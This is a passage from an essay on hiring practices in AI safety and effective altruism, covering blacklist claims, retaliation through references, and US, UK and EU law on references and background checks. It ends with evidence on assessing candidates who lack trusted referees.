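Much of the later criticism concerned the week before publication. Pace sent Nonlinear his list of concerns less than seven days in advance. About 60 hours before the post went up, he spoke to the founders for three hours. They told him the list included exaggerations and fabrications and asked for a week to assemble evidence, but he refused. An acquaintance who read a draft the day before publication warned of errors, and Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before the deadline, the same person sent message records disputing another claim, but Pace and his colleagues decided it was too late. Pace also paid the two former workers $5,000 each after publication, which makes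 it easier for critics to question their motives, even if the money did not influence what they said.

Pace's side had serious reasons for going ahead. The workers feared retaliation, and he had promised them a publication date. Nonlinear had threatened to sue if he published without waiting, which his colleagues saw as intimidation. One colleague argued that investigators held to the critics' standard would never publish. A critic later described the situation, without names, to three journalists. One would have delayed publication, one thought it depended on how good the group's evidence was, and one said she would be very wary of promising sources a date.

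After six months of work, it was probably worth waiting another week to publish. Only five people had been present for many of the disputed events, and Pace had put his full list of concerns to three of them only in the last few days. But Nonlinear needed three months to publish its full reply, so a week might have settled only the claims that a contract or a message could disprove. Publication did at least give the founders specific claims to answer, which the private warnings had never done.

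An employer who hears about a dispute like this should be careful about judging individuals by it. Nothing in the complaints suggests that Nonlinear's other employees did anything wrong, but a manager who vaguely remembers the name could easily hold it against a former intern.

### Are there blacklists in effective altruism and AI safety?

The main public accusation comes from *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, a 2023 EA Forum post about accounts created to post anonymously, often just once. The writer worked at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, a major funder in the field, and claimed that some effective altruism groups keep blacklists, more often in the San Francisco Bay Area than elsewhere.

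The writer offers little evidence and admits that the claim is hard to prove. People had reportedly been told that organisers might have blacklisted them for being "epistemically weak" or "not truth-seeking", which roughly mean reasoning badly or caring too little about what is true. A friend of the writer was refused a scholarship with similar feedback, but it is normal for a single funder to reject an applicant and give a reason, even if the reason was poor. Another anecdote was removed on request, so readers can't assess it.

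The writer did retract one claim, that a conference had overspent and then received money retroactively. The retraction came quickly after the organiser gave the times of three approval emails, all from before the event. This has no direct bearing on blacklists, but the writer had based the conference claim on what volunteers said and on having seen similar cases, and the blacklist claim also relies on what others said. Nobody can answer "some groups use blacklists" with similar records, because it names no group or person.

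Comments on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a post lamenting the amount of anonymous criticism, contain evidence both for and against the risk of blacklists. One commenter had heard from a person who said they were refused an opportunity for not being a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the far future. That person believed the organisation could have known this only from their public writing, but the commenter had heard only their side and thought there might be a misunderstanding. Another commenter pointed to a proposal to score conference attendees, which reportedly gave higher marks for working on AI or at effective altruism organisations and lower marks for working on global poverty. The proposal, which the movement dropped, would have created a central record that could disadvantage people, although the scores reportedly reflected what they worked on and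 not any misconduct.

Other commenters were sceptical. One had criticised about a dozen organisations and thought this had helped on balance. Another suspected that people cite retaliation because it sounds more respectable than fear of embarrassment. A third worried that anonymous posts would persuade others that criticism is dangerous, and so lead to more anonymous posts. These impressions are also weak evidence, since anyone whose criticism had ended their career in the field would be less likely to still be commenting there under their own name.

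None of these accounts includes a list, a message in which one employer tells another to exclude someone, or two organisations that admit rejecting a person for the same shared reason. They also do not compare what happened to critics with what happened to similar people who kept quiet. The blacklist claim is therefore unproved, but it could still be true. British building workers suspected a blacklist for decades and could not prove it existed until the regulator seized the cards it was kept on.

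Informal references may have a similar effect to a blacklist. If eight employers all call the same two well-known researchers, a poor opinion from those two could shut a candidate out of all eight, and each employer would sincerely deny using a blacklist. This is quite plausible given the reliance on trusted endorsements that MATS Research found. An employer can check its own records for this by counting how many rejections in the past two years depended on a remark from another organisation, and how many of those remarks came from the same person.

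### Critics who need a reference from the people they criticised

The anonymous writer thought that even a 1–20% chance that Open Philanthropy had a blacklist made openly questioning one of its grants not worth the risk to their living. Suppose a critic thinks being excluded from the field would be 100 times as bad as speaking up would be good. Speaking up is then not worth the risk if the chance of exclusion is above 1%. A field with no blacklist can therefore lose most of its criticism if people can't be sure that there isn't one. A funder's assurance does little to help, since a funder with a blacklist would give the same one.

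In the same discussion, a staff member at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that it ignores applicants' forum histories when hiring and relies mainly on test tasks. A colleague added that good posts may lead to an invitation to apply but give no advantage afterwards. Employers can give applicants more reason to believe such a rule by not telling graders whose work they are reading.

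References give a former employer an easier way to retaliate than any blacklist. A manager whom an employee reported for ignoring a safety problem can hurt that employee's chances without lying, by saying "brilliant, but hard to manage" or just by pausing for a long time. The employee will probably never find out. GBH cites a National Women's Law Center finding that one in three women who report sexual misconduct at work say they faced retaliation. That figure covers all kinds of retaliation and a different sort of complaint, so it can't be applied directly to AI companies, but it suggests that fear of retaliation is reasonable.

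The problem is hardest when the complaint involved confidential information. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 may need references from a company that accuses them of mishandling such information. A new employer that asks only OpenAI, or only the researchers' friends, will hear one side of the dispute. It should ask both sides what was disclosed, to whom, and whether the researcher had first tried to raise the matter internally. A referee could describe sending a document to a regulator or to a competitor as a breach of trust, though the two acts are very different.

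When a referee criticises someone who once complained about them, the employer can ask for an example of the problem from before the complaint. If the referee praised the person's judgement for two years and began to doubt it the week after the complaint, the change may have more to do with the complaint than with the person. A colleague who has since left the company is often a better source. Employees who expect a dispute can protect themselves somewhat by keeping copies of past performance reviews, where their contract allows, and by telling the next employer about the dispute before the old one does.

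### Rules for passing on a warning

The manager meant no harm by her short, friendly message about Ines. It would have done much less damage if she had first asked whether Ines knew about the enquiry and then included the information in this table.

| Part of the warning | What the manager could have written |
|---|---|
| Named owner | Her own name, with an offer to answer questions from the director or from Ines |
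| Specific conduct | Ines described one unpublished result at a party last year; she admitted it, and her supervisor dealt with it |
| Stated purpose | To help the director decide how to share draft bills with her, and for nothing else |
| Expiry date | Two years after the party, unless something similar happens |
| Correction | A promise to write again if any of this proves wrong, and a request not to forward it |

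The owner of a warning should be someone who will stand behind it, but need not be the original witness. Leila might let the manager describe what she saw, as long as the manager doesn't name her. If nobody will own a warning, the organisation should not pass it on. This rule will suppress some true warnings from frightened people, but they can still go to an intermediary such as an escrow.

Describing the conduct also helps the person who receives the warning avoid overreacting. The director would have read that Ines made one mistake and admitted it, and might well have chosen her. If the manager can't describe any conduct, she has only an impression and should keep it to herself.

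Stating the purpose of a warning limits who needs to hear it. The manager would have no reason to mention the party if Ines had applied for a job that involved no confidential material. For the same reason, organisations should answer questions about particular candidates and not circulate names. Each new employer then has to make its own enquiries, which is slower and will let some offenders through, but a mistake by one employer is less likely to spread to the others. Unrequested warnings should be rare. One is justified if, say, a witness saw someone copy model weights and that person is about to take a job guarding another company's weights. The witness's employer should then ring the other company the same day. Even an urgent call can include the caller's name and what the witness saw.

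How long a warning lasts should depend on the conduct. Two years seems long enough for a single careless act, but a proven theft should count for much longer. Anyone who passes on a warning should also give the date of the conduct, or the next person to hear it will assume it is recent. The Jubilee Line worker was still being turned away nine years after the project for having gone along with other people.

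Organisations are most likely to neglect correction, because it requires a record of everyone they told. The Consulting Association destroyed the lists of names that companies faxed to it for checking, and Donegan could delete her spreadsheet but not the copies. A small nonprofit can manage with one line in the candidate's file for each disclosure, giving the date, the recipient and the exact words. It should let the candidate see that line unless this would expose a source. If the manager later learns that the result Ines described was already public, she can look up who heard otherwise and write to them promptly.

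## What the law allows employers and referees to say and do

At the start of 2026, no general law in the United States or the United Kingdom stopped an employer from contacting somea candidate had not named, and SHRM tells American employers the same. The manager therefore broke no law just by messaging Leila. Legal trouble is more likely to come from who gathered the information, what the referee said, how the employer recorded and shared the information, and why the employer rejected a candidate.

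### A manager's call and an investigator's report

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit bureaus and also companies that tell employers about people's character. Under the U.S. Code, a "consumer report" must come from a consumer reporting agency. An agency is anyone who, for fees or dues or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

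The manager gathers information only for her own employer, so she is not an agency, and the Act does not require her to give notice or get consent. The Act also does not count a person's account of their own dealings with the candidate as a consumer report. In a 2011 commentary, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff applied this exclusion to a former employer who describes an employee's work. The same description becomes a consumer report if a screening company collects it and passes it on.

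If the nonprofit paid a firm to call the same people and ask the same questions, the Act would apply, and the result would be an "investigative consumer report" because the firm had interviewed people about Ines's character. FTC staff count a call as an interview if it asks whether the employer ever disciplined the person, but not if it only confirms dates and job titles. They also read "employment" broadly enough to include contractors and a nonprofit's volunteers, so calling a post a fellowship may not avoid the Act.

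Recruiters who call referees while filling a job have their own exemption. The candidate must agree to the enquiries before they start, and agree again before the recruiter passes on the results. The recruiter must confirm any spoken consent in writing within three business days. If the candidate asks what is in the file, the recruiter must answer within five business days but need not name the sources.

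California also has its own law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). Section 1786.2 of the California Civil Code covers information about character obtained "through any means", so a firm that only reads a candidate's social media may fall within it. ICRAA is narrower than the federal Act in another way, because it applies only to agencies that work for fees or dues. The manager's own call also falls outside ICRAA. But if she looks up court records herself, section 1786.53 requires her to give Ines a copy within seven days unless Ines has waived her right to one.

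These laws apply less clearly to software that compiles information about applicants. Fortune (2026) reports that job seekers have sued Eightfold, whose hiring tool Microsoft and PayPal use, for allegedly compiling secret reports on them. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint alleges that the tool labels people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold disputes the claims. FindLaw notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sided with workers on this question in a 2024 circular but withdrew the circular in May 2025. Until the courts settle the question, an employer that buys such a tool would be wise to notify applicants and get their consent.

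### Notice, consent and a copy

| Stage | Federal Act | California's ICRAA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | Separate written notice and the candidate's written permission | The same, and the notice must name the agency, the purpose, and the nature and scope of the enquiry |
| During the check | A description of its nature and scope within five days, if the candidate asks | A copy within three business days of the employer receiving the report, if the candidate ticked a box asking for one |
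| Before a rejection based on the report | A copy of the report and a summary of the candidate's rights | No separate copy, but the federal duty still applies |
| After the rejection | The agency's name, the right to dispute the report, and a free copy on request within 60 days | The agency's name and address |

Guidance from the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, explains the federal steps. The California steps come mainly from section 1786.16 of the California Civil Code. If the nonprofit hires Ines after buying a report, federal law does not require it to show her what the investigator wrote, but California law does if she ticked the box.

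The agency also has duties under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports*. It may not report damaging information from an interview unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm the information with someone who has independent and direct knowledge, or the person interviewed is the best possible source. The researcher at the conference was repeating a story, so an outside investigator would have had to look for a witness before reporting the story. The manager has no such duty, so the law protects candidates least when a check is informal.

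Section 1786.10 of the California Civil Code, which FindLaw lists as current on January 1, 2026, lets candidates inspect an agency's file on them and learn which employers received reports in the past three years. The agency can withhold its interviewees' names unless the candidate sues. The federal Act also stops agencies from reporting most negative information after seven years, but according to the text published by the FTC, that limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, so few engineers at AI companies would benefit from it.

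Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide, says a candidate can sue under ICRAA for the greater of actual damages or $10,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The courts have said little about whether the $10,000 applies to each report or to each breach. The firm's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites Connor v. First Student (2018), in which California's Supreme Court held that ICRAA and the state's credit-reporting law can apply to the same report, and that an employer may have to comply with both.

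### The complaint about counterintelligence checks

In *Stealth Stealing* (2026), Tom Lyons told a Senate committee that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking whether a candidate is under foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He argues that a company should not have to show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. He wants Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks.

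Just Security proposes a narrower override that would remove only the procedural duties, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. Other applicants in California would keep their rights.

Lyons has a point, because a foreign agent who reads the report learns what the investigator found and can adjust their story. But ICRAA still lets a company run the check with notice and consent, and a large lab can avoid most of the Act's requirements by using its own security staff. ICRAA also exempts reports that an employer seeks because it suspects the subject of wrongdoing. The wording of this exemption does not clearly exclude job applicants, but an employer would be stretching it by treating every foreign tie as grounds for suspicion.

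To keep the assessment secret, as Lyons wants, Congress would have to change the federal Act as well as override California's law. The Act requires the company to notify candidates, get their written permission, and give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Its national security exception covers only federal agencies investigating access to classified information, and even they must give the person a copy when the investigation ends, with any classified parts removed.

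Candidates would lose the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose a report confuses a researcher with a director of a Chinese defence company who has the same name. Unless she sees a copy and can point out the wrong date of birth, the lab turns her down, and the next lab may buy the same report. Errors like this would fall mostly on people with foreign ties, because they are checked most closely. A candidate who never learned of the check would also find it hard to show that the lab had discriminated against her.

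Congress has already found a compromise for a similar problem. Around 2000, employers complained that the Act hampered outside investigations of workplace misconduct, and the FTC urged Congress to make these investigations easier while keeping employees' basic safeguards. In 2003 Congress exempted the investigations from the notice and consent rules, but an employer that punishes someone because of the findings must give them a summary, without naming sources. A narrow override for AI jobs could copy this, preferably requiring the summary before the rejection. The researcher could then correct the date of birth without learning how the investigator had worked. Government vetting under NSPM-11 would not give her that chance unless the agency also agreed to tell her what it had found.

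A separate dispute concerns how far the federal Act already overrides state law. In October 2025 the CFPB reversed its 2022 position and declared that the Act displaces all state laws on the contents of consumer reports. *What the CFPB's Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*, from the consumer-law nonprofit NCLC, rejects that reading. Even if the CFPB is right, ICRAA's rules on notice and copies seem to survive, because they concern how an employer obtains and shares a report, not what it contains.

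### Honest criticism and defamation

A referee defames a candidate by making a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else. Truth is a defence. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 also requires that the statement caused serious harm or is likely to cause it. A statement heard by only one person can meet this test, for example if it lost the candidate a job. Saying "I only heard this" is no defence, because the law generally treats someone who repeats an accusation as if they had made it.

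Referees can still be frank because qualified privilege protects an honest statement to someone with a proper interest in hearing it, even if the statement turns out to be false. Section 47(c) of the California Civil Code expressly covers a current or former employer who answers a prospective employer's request, as long as the answer is based on credible evidence. It also lets the referee say whether they would rehire the person. Leila is not an employer, but another part of the section protects people who answer a request from someone with an interest in the answer. The researcher at the conference would have a harder time claiming the privilege because nobody had asked for the warning.

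Speakers lose the privilege if they act with malice. In the English case Horrocks v Lowe (1974), the House of Lords said this happens when they do not believe what they say or when their main motive is improper, such as spite. A prejudiced or careless speaker who sincerely believes the statement usually keeps the privilege. Similarly, in the California case Noel v. River Hills Wilsons (2003), an appeal court held that a former employer's negligent mistake in a reference was not malice.

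Telling too many people also forfeits the privilege. In Watt v Longsdon (1929), a company director received a letter accusing an overseas manager of misconduct. He showed it to the company's chairman and the manager's wife. The Court of Appeal held that the privilege covered showing it to the chairman, who had a business reason to know, but not to the wife. By the same reasoning, Leila's message to the manager is probably protected. The same words posted to a chat group of 200 researchers probably would not be, because most of them are not deciding whether to hire Ines.

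### Careless criticism and misleading praise

British referees also have a duty of care, which privilege does not remove. In Spring v Guardian Assurance (1994), an insurance salesman lost the chance of a new job after his old company described him as dishonest in a reference. The trial judge found that he had been incompetent but honest, and that the company had believed what it wrote and had not acted with malice. The House of Lords still decided, by four to one, that an employer must take reasonable care when preparing an employee's reference. A referee in Britain can therefore be liable for an honest mistake that better checking would have prevented.

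Later rulings explain what care requires. In Bartholomew v Hackney (1998), the Court of Appeal said a reference must be true, accurate and fair, but need not tell the whole story. In Cox v Sun Alliance Life (2001), it held that an employer should not suggest dishonesty without a reasonable investigation and reasonable grounds for believing it. A former supervisor who writes that Ines "leaked results", without checking whether they were already public, would run a real risk of breaching this duty. These cases concern employers, and it is less certain that a friend such as Leila owes the same duty.

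Praise can also make a referee liable. In Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District (1997), a 13-year-old student alleged that a vice principal had molested her. According to her complaint, officials in districts where he had previously worked knew of similar accusations against him but wrote warm recommendation letters that didn't mention them. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue over the letters. It held that a referee must not misrepresent a former employee's character if doing so creates a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others.

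The officials risked liability because they praised the man while leaving out facts that made the praise misleading. They could have avoided this by refusing to write or by confirming only that he had worked there. A referee who calls a biologist completely safe with hazardous material, knowing that she has given dangerous methods to strangers, could face a similar claim if someone is injured. The theft of model weights might cause only financial loss, which Randi W. does not cover, but the deceived employer might sue for misrepresentation. In England, a new employer might also sue over careless praise under Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), in which the House of Lords recognised liability for negligent statements that others rely on.

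A referee can avoid both risks by giving a reference that is neither harsh nor flattering. Tom can say that Ines handled shared code carefully for a year and that he never saw her with hazardous information. If both statements are true, he is not liable for malice or false praise. He can also decline to give a reference, since neither country generally requires private employers to provide one, except for some regulated financial jobs in Britain.

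### Who can read the notes

UK data protection law lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. The organisation usually has a month to reply, and since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 the statute has expressly required only a reasonable and proportionate search. The right covers opinions as well as facts. If Ines applied to a British nonprofit, she could ask for the manager's interview notes and written impressions of her, along with emails about her.

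The candidate could not usually get the references. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts references given in confidence for employment, training or voluntary work from her right of access, whether the organisation wrote or received them. The organisation does not have to tell her about them either. But the manager's own comment, such as "too risky after what Leila said", is probably not a reference, so the manager may have to disclose it after removing anything that identifies Leila.

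The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no matching exemption for references. An employer can withhold details to protect another person's rights, and national laws may add limits, but marking a reference "confidential" does not guarantee that it can be kept from the candidate. An employer that obtains information about a candidate from someone else must normally tell the candidate so within a month and say where the information came from. French law also forbids employers to collect personal information about job applicants by a method they have not told the applicant about beforehand, so a secret backchannel check that is lawful in the UK may be unlawful in France.

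EU and English courts have also differed on spoken disclosures. In Endemol Shine Finland (2024), the EU's highest court held that passing on information orally can count as processing if it comes from an organised file. An English judge had held in Scott v LGBT Foundation (2020), under an older statute, that a purely spoken disclosure did not. A manager in the EU who reads from her notes over the phone should assume that the GDPR applies.

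In the United States, a rejected applicant has no general federal right to see an employer's notes. California's consumer privacy law has covered job applicants' data since 2023, but only at fairly large for-profit businesses and some others that trade heavily in data. Ines could use it against a big AI company, but not a six-person nonprofit. Section 1198.5 of California's Labor Code lets employees inspect their personnel files, but not letters of reference or reports obtained before they were hired.

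Employers cannot promise complete confidentiality, because a court in either country can order them to produce their notes. Discarding the notes early would go against the EEOC and FTC guidance, which is to keep hiring records for at least a year, and until the case ends if someone files a charge of discrimination. California generally requires employers to keep them for four years. Managers there also need everyone's consent before recording a confidential phone call, including with software that records the call to transcribe it.

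### Lists of people to avoid

Section 1050 of the California Labor Code makes it a crime for an employer to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting another job. Under section 1054, the worker can sue for three times the loss. An employer may lawfully give a truthful statement, on request, about why the person left. But under section 1053, a statement is initial evidence of a violation if nobody requested it, or if it carries a hidden mark or signal that means something different from its words. An unprompted call to a rival employer is therefore risky, though the caller can still argue that what they said was true. Competing employers that agree not to hire certain people may also break antitrust law.

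No law specifically protected British building workers from blacklists when the regulator raided the Consulting Association. The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010 followed a year later. They prohibit compiling, using, selling or supplying a list of trade union members or people who take part in union activities, if its purpose is to help employers discriminate against them. A worker refused a job because of such a list can go to an employment tribunal, which must award at least £5,000 if it orders compensation.

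A private list of researchers who supposedly leak or reason badly would fall outside the regulations unless it also targeted union activity. Its compilers would still have to follow data protection law, which requires them to use the information fairly, keep it accurate and, in most cases, tell people they are on the list. US law has no exact equivalent to the regulations, but the National Labor Relations Act bars employers from rejecting applicants because of union activity.

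A group of AI safety organisations that records concerns about candidates in a shared spreadsheet, and checks it before hiring, may count as a consumer reporting agency in the United States even if nobody charges for access. The FTC staff's commentary gives the similar example of finance companies that pool information about borrowers on a cooperative nonprofit basis. If so, the group might have the duties listed in the FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a "consumer reporting agency"?*, including following reasonable procedures for accuracy, giving candidates access to their files, and investigating disputed entries. Answering a single enquiry about a former employee would not make an organisation an agency, because it would not be doing so regularly.

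People who have complained about an employer get some protection from bad references. The US Supreme Court held in Robinson v. Shell Oil (1997) that former employees can sue over a reference given in retaliation for a discrimination complaint. In Woodward v Abbey National (2006), the English Court of Appeal allowed a former employee to claim that her old employer had harmed her job search because she was a whistleblower. It is harder to bring a claim against a prospective employer. In Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council (2025), the same court held that the UK's general whistleblowing law does not protect outside job applicants. A British lab could therefore reject someone for whistleblowing elsewhere without breaking that particular law.

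### When a referee reveals health, religion or pregnancy

If Leila had added that Ines was pregnant, the manager would not have broken the law by hearing it, but she could not lawfully have rejected Ines because of it. Under EEOC and FTC guidance, discrimination law applies however an employer obtained the information. The law covers race, religion, sex, national origin, disability, genetic information, and age for people 40 or older. The main federal law on these subjects applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, but California's covers most employers with five or more, including the six-person nonprofit. The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies to employers of any size.

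An employer that ignores what it heard may still struggle to prove that it did. If the manager learned of the pregnancy on Monday and rejected Ines on Tuesday, a tribunal would want to know what else had changed. The manager should stop the referee, keep the remark away from whoever makes the decision, and record the real reasons for it. Informal calls carry more of this risk because a friend chatting about a candidate's life is more likely to reveal such information than a supervisor answering planned questions.

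The rules on health are stricter. American employers covered by disability law may not ask a candidate or a referee medical questions before making a conditional offer. UK law also restricts questions about health before an offer, with exceptions such as finding out whether a candidate can do an essential part of the job. Under the EEOC and FTC guidance, if a referee describes a problem that turns out to stem from a disability, the employer should let the candidate show that they can do the work.

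British law also protects some philosophical beliefs. In Grainger v Nicholson (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could qualify. Longtermism might meet the same test, and the Equality Act protects people who lack a belief as well as those who hold it. A British funder could therefore face a claim if it marks a candidate down because a friend says they are "not really a longtermist".

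An employer that asks only Chinese-born candidates about their foreign contacts during a security check treats them differently because of their national origin. It should put those questions to everyone applying for the same sensitive job. US law has an exception for jobs subject to national security requirements under a statute or executive order, but a lab's own security policy does not qualify.

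### Common acts and their main risks

These are the main risks as the law stood at the start of 2026.

| Act | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| Ringing a former colleague the candidate did not list | Discrimination, if the call reveals a protected trait that affects the decision; in the EU, failing to inform the candidate |
| Paying an investigator to ring referees | Breach of the US duties of notice, consent and copy |
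| Recording a reference call secretly | In California, a claim under the state's recording law |
| Giving an honest but unchecked bad reference | In the UK, negligence under Spring; in California, little risk without malice |
| Repeating a rumour in a large chat group | Defamation, probably without the protection of privilege |
| Praising someone while hiding a known danger | In California, liability under Randi W. if someone is physically injured |
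| Telling a new employer something false to block a hire | Defamation and, in California, a crime and triple damages under sections 1050 and 1054 |
| Keeping a shared spreadsheet of people to avoid | In the US, becoming a consumer reporting agency; in the UK and EU, breach of data protection law |
| Listing union members so that employers can exclude them | In the UK, breach of the 2010 blacklisting regulations |
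| Giving a bad reference because someone complained of discrimination | A claim for retaliation in the US or victimisation in the UK |
| Asking a referee about a candidate's health before an offer | Breach of disability law in the US or the Equality Act in the UK |

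## Assessing candidates who have no one to vouch for them

A nonprofit can follow every legal rule on references and still turn away good candidates because nobody it trusts has met them. Suppose the nonprofit that hired Ines now wants someone to coordinate its biological evaluations and report the results to health agencies. One applicant, Miriam, has worked in a public health department for 20 years. She has no contacts in AI safety, and nobody at the nonprofit has heard of her referees.

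### Who lacks a usable vouch

Mid-career entrants like Miriam have often worked with dozens of people who could describe them accurately, but AI safety employers can't tell what any of those people mean by "excellent". A recent graduate of a university the employer doesn't know has the same problem and fewer referees to choose from.

People who live far from the field's main cities have fewer chances to work beside someone the employer trusts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes how its writer got those chances through a six-month fellowship in the San Francisco Bay Area. The writer can't imagine having entered this kind of work from outside without something similar. A parent in Nairobi may be just as capable but unable to move for six months.

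Some candidates have no one to vouch for them because they left their last job in conflict. Employers usually want to hear from the last manager, who may be hostile or bound by an agreement to say nothing. If the candidate had complained about that manager, a bad reference could be retaliation.

Some outsiders do get hired. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a panel discussion, says that people get hired mostly through referrals and familiarity with the field. But one of the panellists, a manager at the safety organisation Apollo Research, came from outside the field, having previously worked at places including Singapore's Public Service Division.

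### Missing evidence and bad evidence

If nobody was in a position to vouch for Miriam, the lack of a vouch is not evidence against her. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that one candidate in ten talks loosely about secrets, and that a typical former colleague would vouch for 60% of candidates without this fault and 30% of those with it. If a colleague who knows the candidate declines to vouch, that is weak evidence of the fault. The likelihood ratio is 70%/40%, or 1.75, which raises the risk from 10% to about 16%. If the employer knows none of the candidate's colleagues, the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 10%.

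A fair-minded manager still has some reason to prefer a candidate with a vouch, because one vouch lowers the risk to about 5%. Miriam will therefore tend to lose to insiders until the manager collects other evidence about her.

Referees the manager doesn't know can supply some of it. Suppose such a referee would praise the discretion of 80% of discreet candidates and 60% of indiscreet ones. Praise from one such referee lowers the risk only to about 8%. Praise from three independent ones lowers it to about 4.5%, slightly below the risk after a single vouch from a trusted colleague. The calls take about an hour.

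### What outsiders and employers told interviewers in 2026

An interview study of AI safety recruitment in 2026 suggests that many employers have trouble collecting this evidence. The interviewers spoke to 7 organisation leaders or talent practitioners and to 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field. The professionals had an average of 15 years of experience in work such as law, government, health care and technology.

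Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community. Candidates did well if they had attended the right events, joined the right programmes and learned the vocabulary. Someone who had spent a year going to conferences could pass without caring much about the mission, while Miriam could fail after two decades of protecting the public. A better test comes from a hiring manager at a small group in the field, who said in an online discussion that candidates need to take the risks of AI seriously but don't have to know the phrase "takeoff speed".

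Three organisations said they struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which credentials mattered. One person who matches candidates with employers had been asked to screen for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", none of which had a shared definition. In a comment on the study, someone with more than 20 years in public health said several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. That seems an odd objection to someone who would handle hazardous information. MATS Research found that governance organisations considered direct government experience and policy knowledge their most important skills gap.

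Employers have reasons to distrust a strong CV. One recruiter in the study met applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate whose background seemed a poorer match excelled.

One interviewee withheld criticism from organisations that also served as references and were in close contact with other possible employers. A candidate who points out that a values question is unfair risks losing the only vouch they might get in the field. Employers therefore hear too little about the faults in their hiring. The study suggests that an intermediary could collect candidates' comments and pass them on in aggregate, but this would work only if enough people commented to hide who said what.

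The study can't show how common any of these problems are. Most candidates volunteered in response to the interviewers' earlier article about obstacles to entering the field, so people who had met obstacles were more likely to take part. The interviewers said in that article that they were also trying to enter the field and were biased towards seeing a gap. They did not separate candidates who had found jobs from those still looking, or compare outsiders with equally skilled insiders. But the accounts of values questions came from people on the hiring side, who had less reason to complain about such questions.

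### Experiments with letters and ratings

Economists have tested the effect of giving references to workers who lack useful ones. In *The Value of Reference Letters*, Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020) studied unemployed South Africans aged 18 to 34 who had worked before but had no university degree. They designed a form on which a former employer could rate skills such as literacy, numeracy and teamwork. They encouraged 441 people to get the form completed, and 31% returned one. They then sent 2,050 applications to real vacancies on these people's behalf, attaching the completed form to only some of the applications.

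Employers responded to 4.2% of applications without a letter and 6.7% of those with one. Women accounted for the gain, and their response rate roughly doubled. The letters also helped employers identify more able candidates. The job seekers had taken a mathematics and reading test, but employers never saw the scores. Scoring one standard deviation higher raised the chance of a response by 0.6 percentage points without a letter and 2.6 points with one.

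Letters that gave the top rating in every category did not help applicants, apparently because employers didn't believe them. The employers were wrong, since these applicants had done best on the test. A manager who hears only praise from Miriam's old director should therefore ask for an example before discounting it.

In a second experiment, with 1,267 other job seekers, Abel and colleagues encouraged half to obtain a letter. The encouragement raised women's employment rate three months later by 5.9 percentage points, from about 12% in the comparison group. It had no detectable effect on men, and the effect on men and women together was not statistically significant.

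Few of these job seekers had letters beforehand, and most said they had never asked for one. When the researchers encouraged people to ask, only about 4% of those who did said the employer had refused. Newcomers to AI safety may also be giving up too early on referees who would be willing to help.

A much larger experiment in a rich country found smaller effects. Heller and Kessler (2021), in *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, studied 43,409 participants in New York City's summer jobs programme. They turned supervisors' survey answers into letters of recommendation and sent the letters to a random group of participants with high enough ratings. The letters raised employment the following year by 3 percentage points, from 70%, and earnings over four years by $1,349, or 4.9%. The lasting gains went to the people with the best ratings. Heller and Kessler wrote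 in the 2021 paper that the letters help employers find good matches, but in the 2024 version they wrote only that the letters may do so.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) gave new workers both a job and a reference. On the online marketplace oDesk, 3,767 people applied for ten hours of data entry at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random and publicly rated those who did the work from one to five. Half of those hired could also receive a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four. The others could receive only a bland sentence saying it had been a pleasure to work with them.

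| Workers | Not hired by Pallais | Hired, bland comment | Hired, eligible for detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the site: found work in the next two months | 12% | 30% | About the same as with the bland comment |
| Experienced on the site: found work in the next two months | 55% | 53% | 69% |

A job and a bland comment raised new workers' average earnings over the two months from about $10 to $27. Making the comment detailed had no significant further effect on their earnings, but it raised experienced workers' average earnings from $101 to $187. Among workers who scored four or five, however, a detailed comment revealing that they had missed the deadline reduced their earnings by about $35.

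The timing suggests that the ratings helped, and that being hired did not help by itself. The workers Pallais hired were no more likely to get other work while other employers could see only that they had been hired. They became more likely to get it in the week after their ratings became public. Pallais also cites research on oDesk agencies, in which established workers vouched for new ones in return for a share of the new workers' pay. Agency members found first jobs more easily, but membership stopped helping once they had ratings.

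These experiments all concerned skill and ordinary reliability in junior jobs. They make it plausible that structured evidence from strangers can help AI safety employers judge Miriam's work, but they don't show whether it can help them judge her discretion.

### Substitutes for a vouch

| Substitute | What it can add | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work trial | Direct evidence of skill and working habits | Supervisors' time; hard for people with jobs, children or visa limits |
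| Fellowship | Months of observation and a mentor who can vouch | Fierce competition, and often a move or a pay cut |
| Structured references from outside the field | Accounts of how the candidate handled real confidential material | About an hour of calls; the employer can't calibrate the referees |
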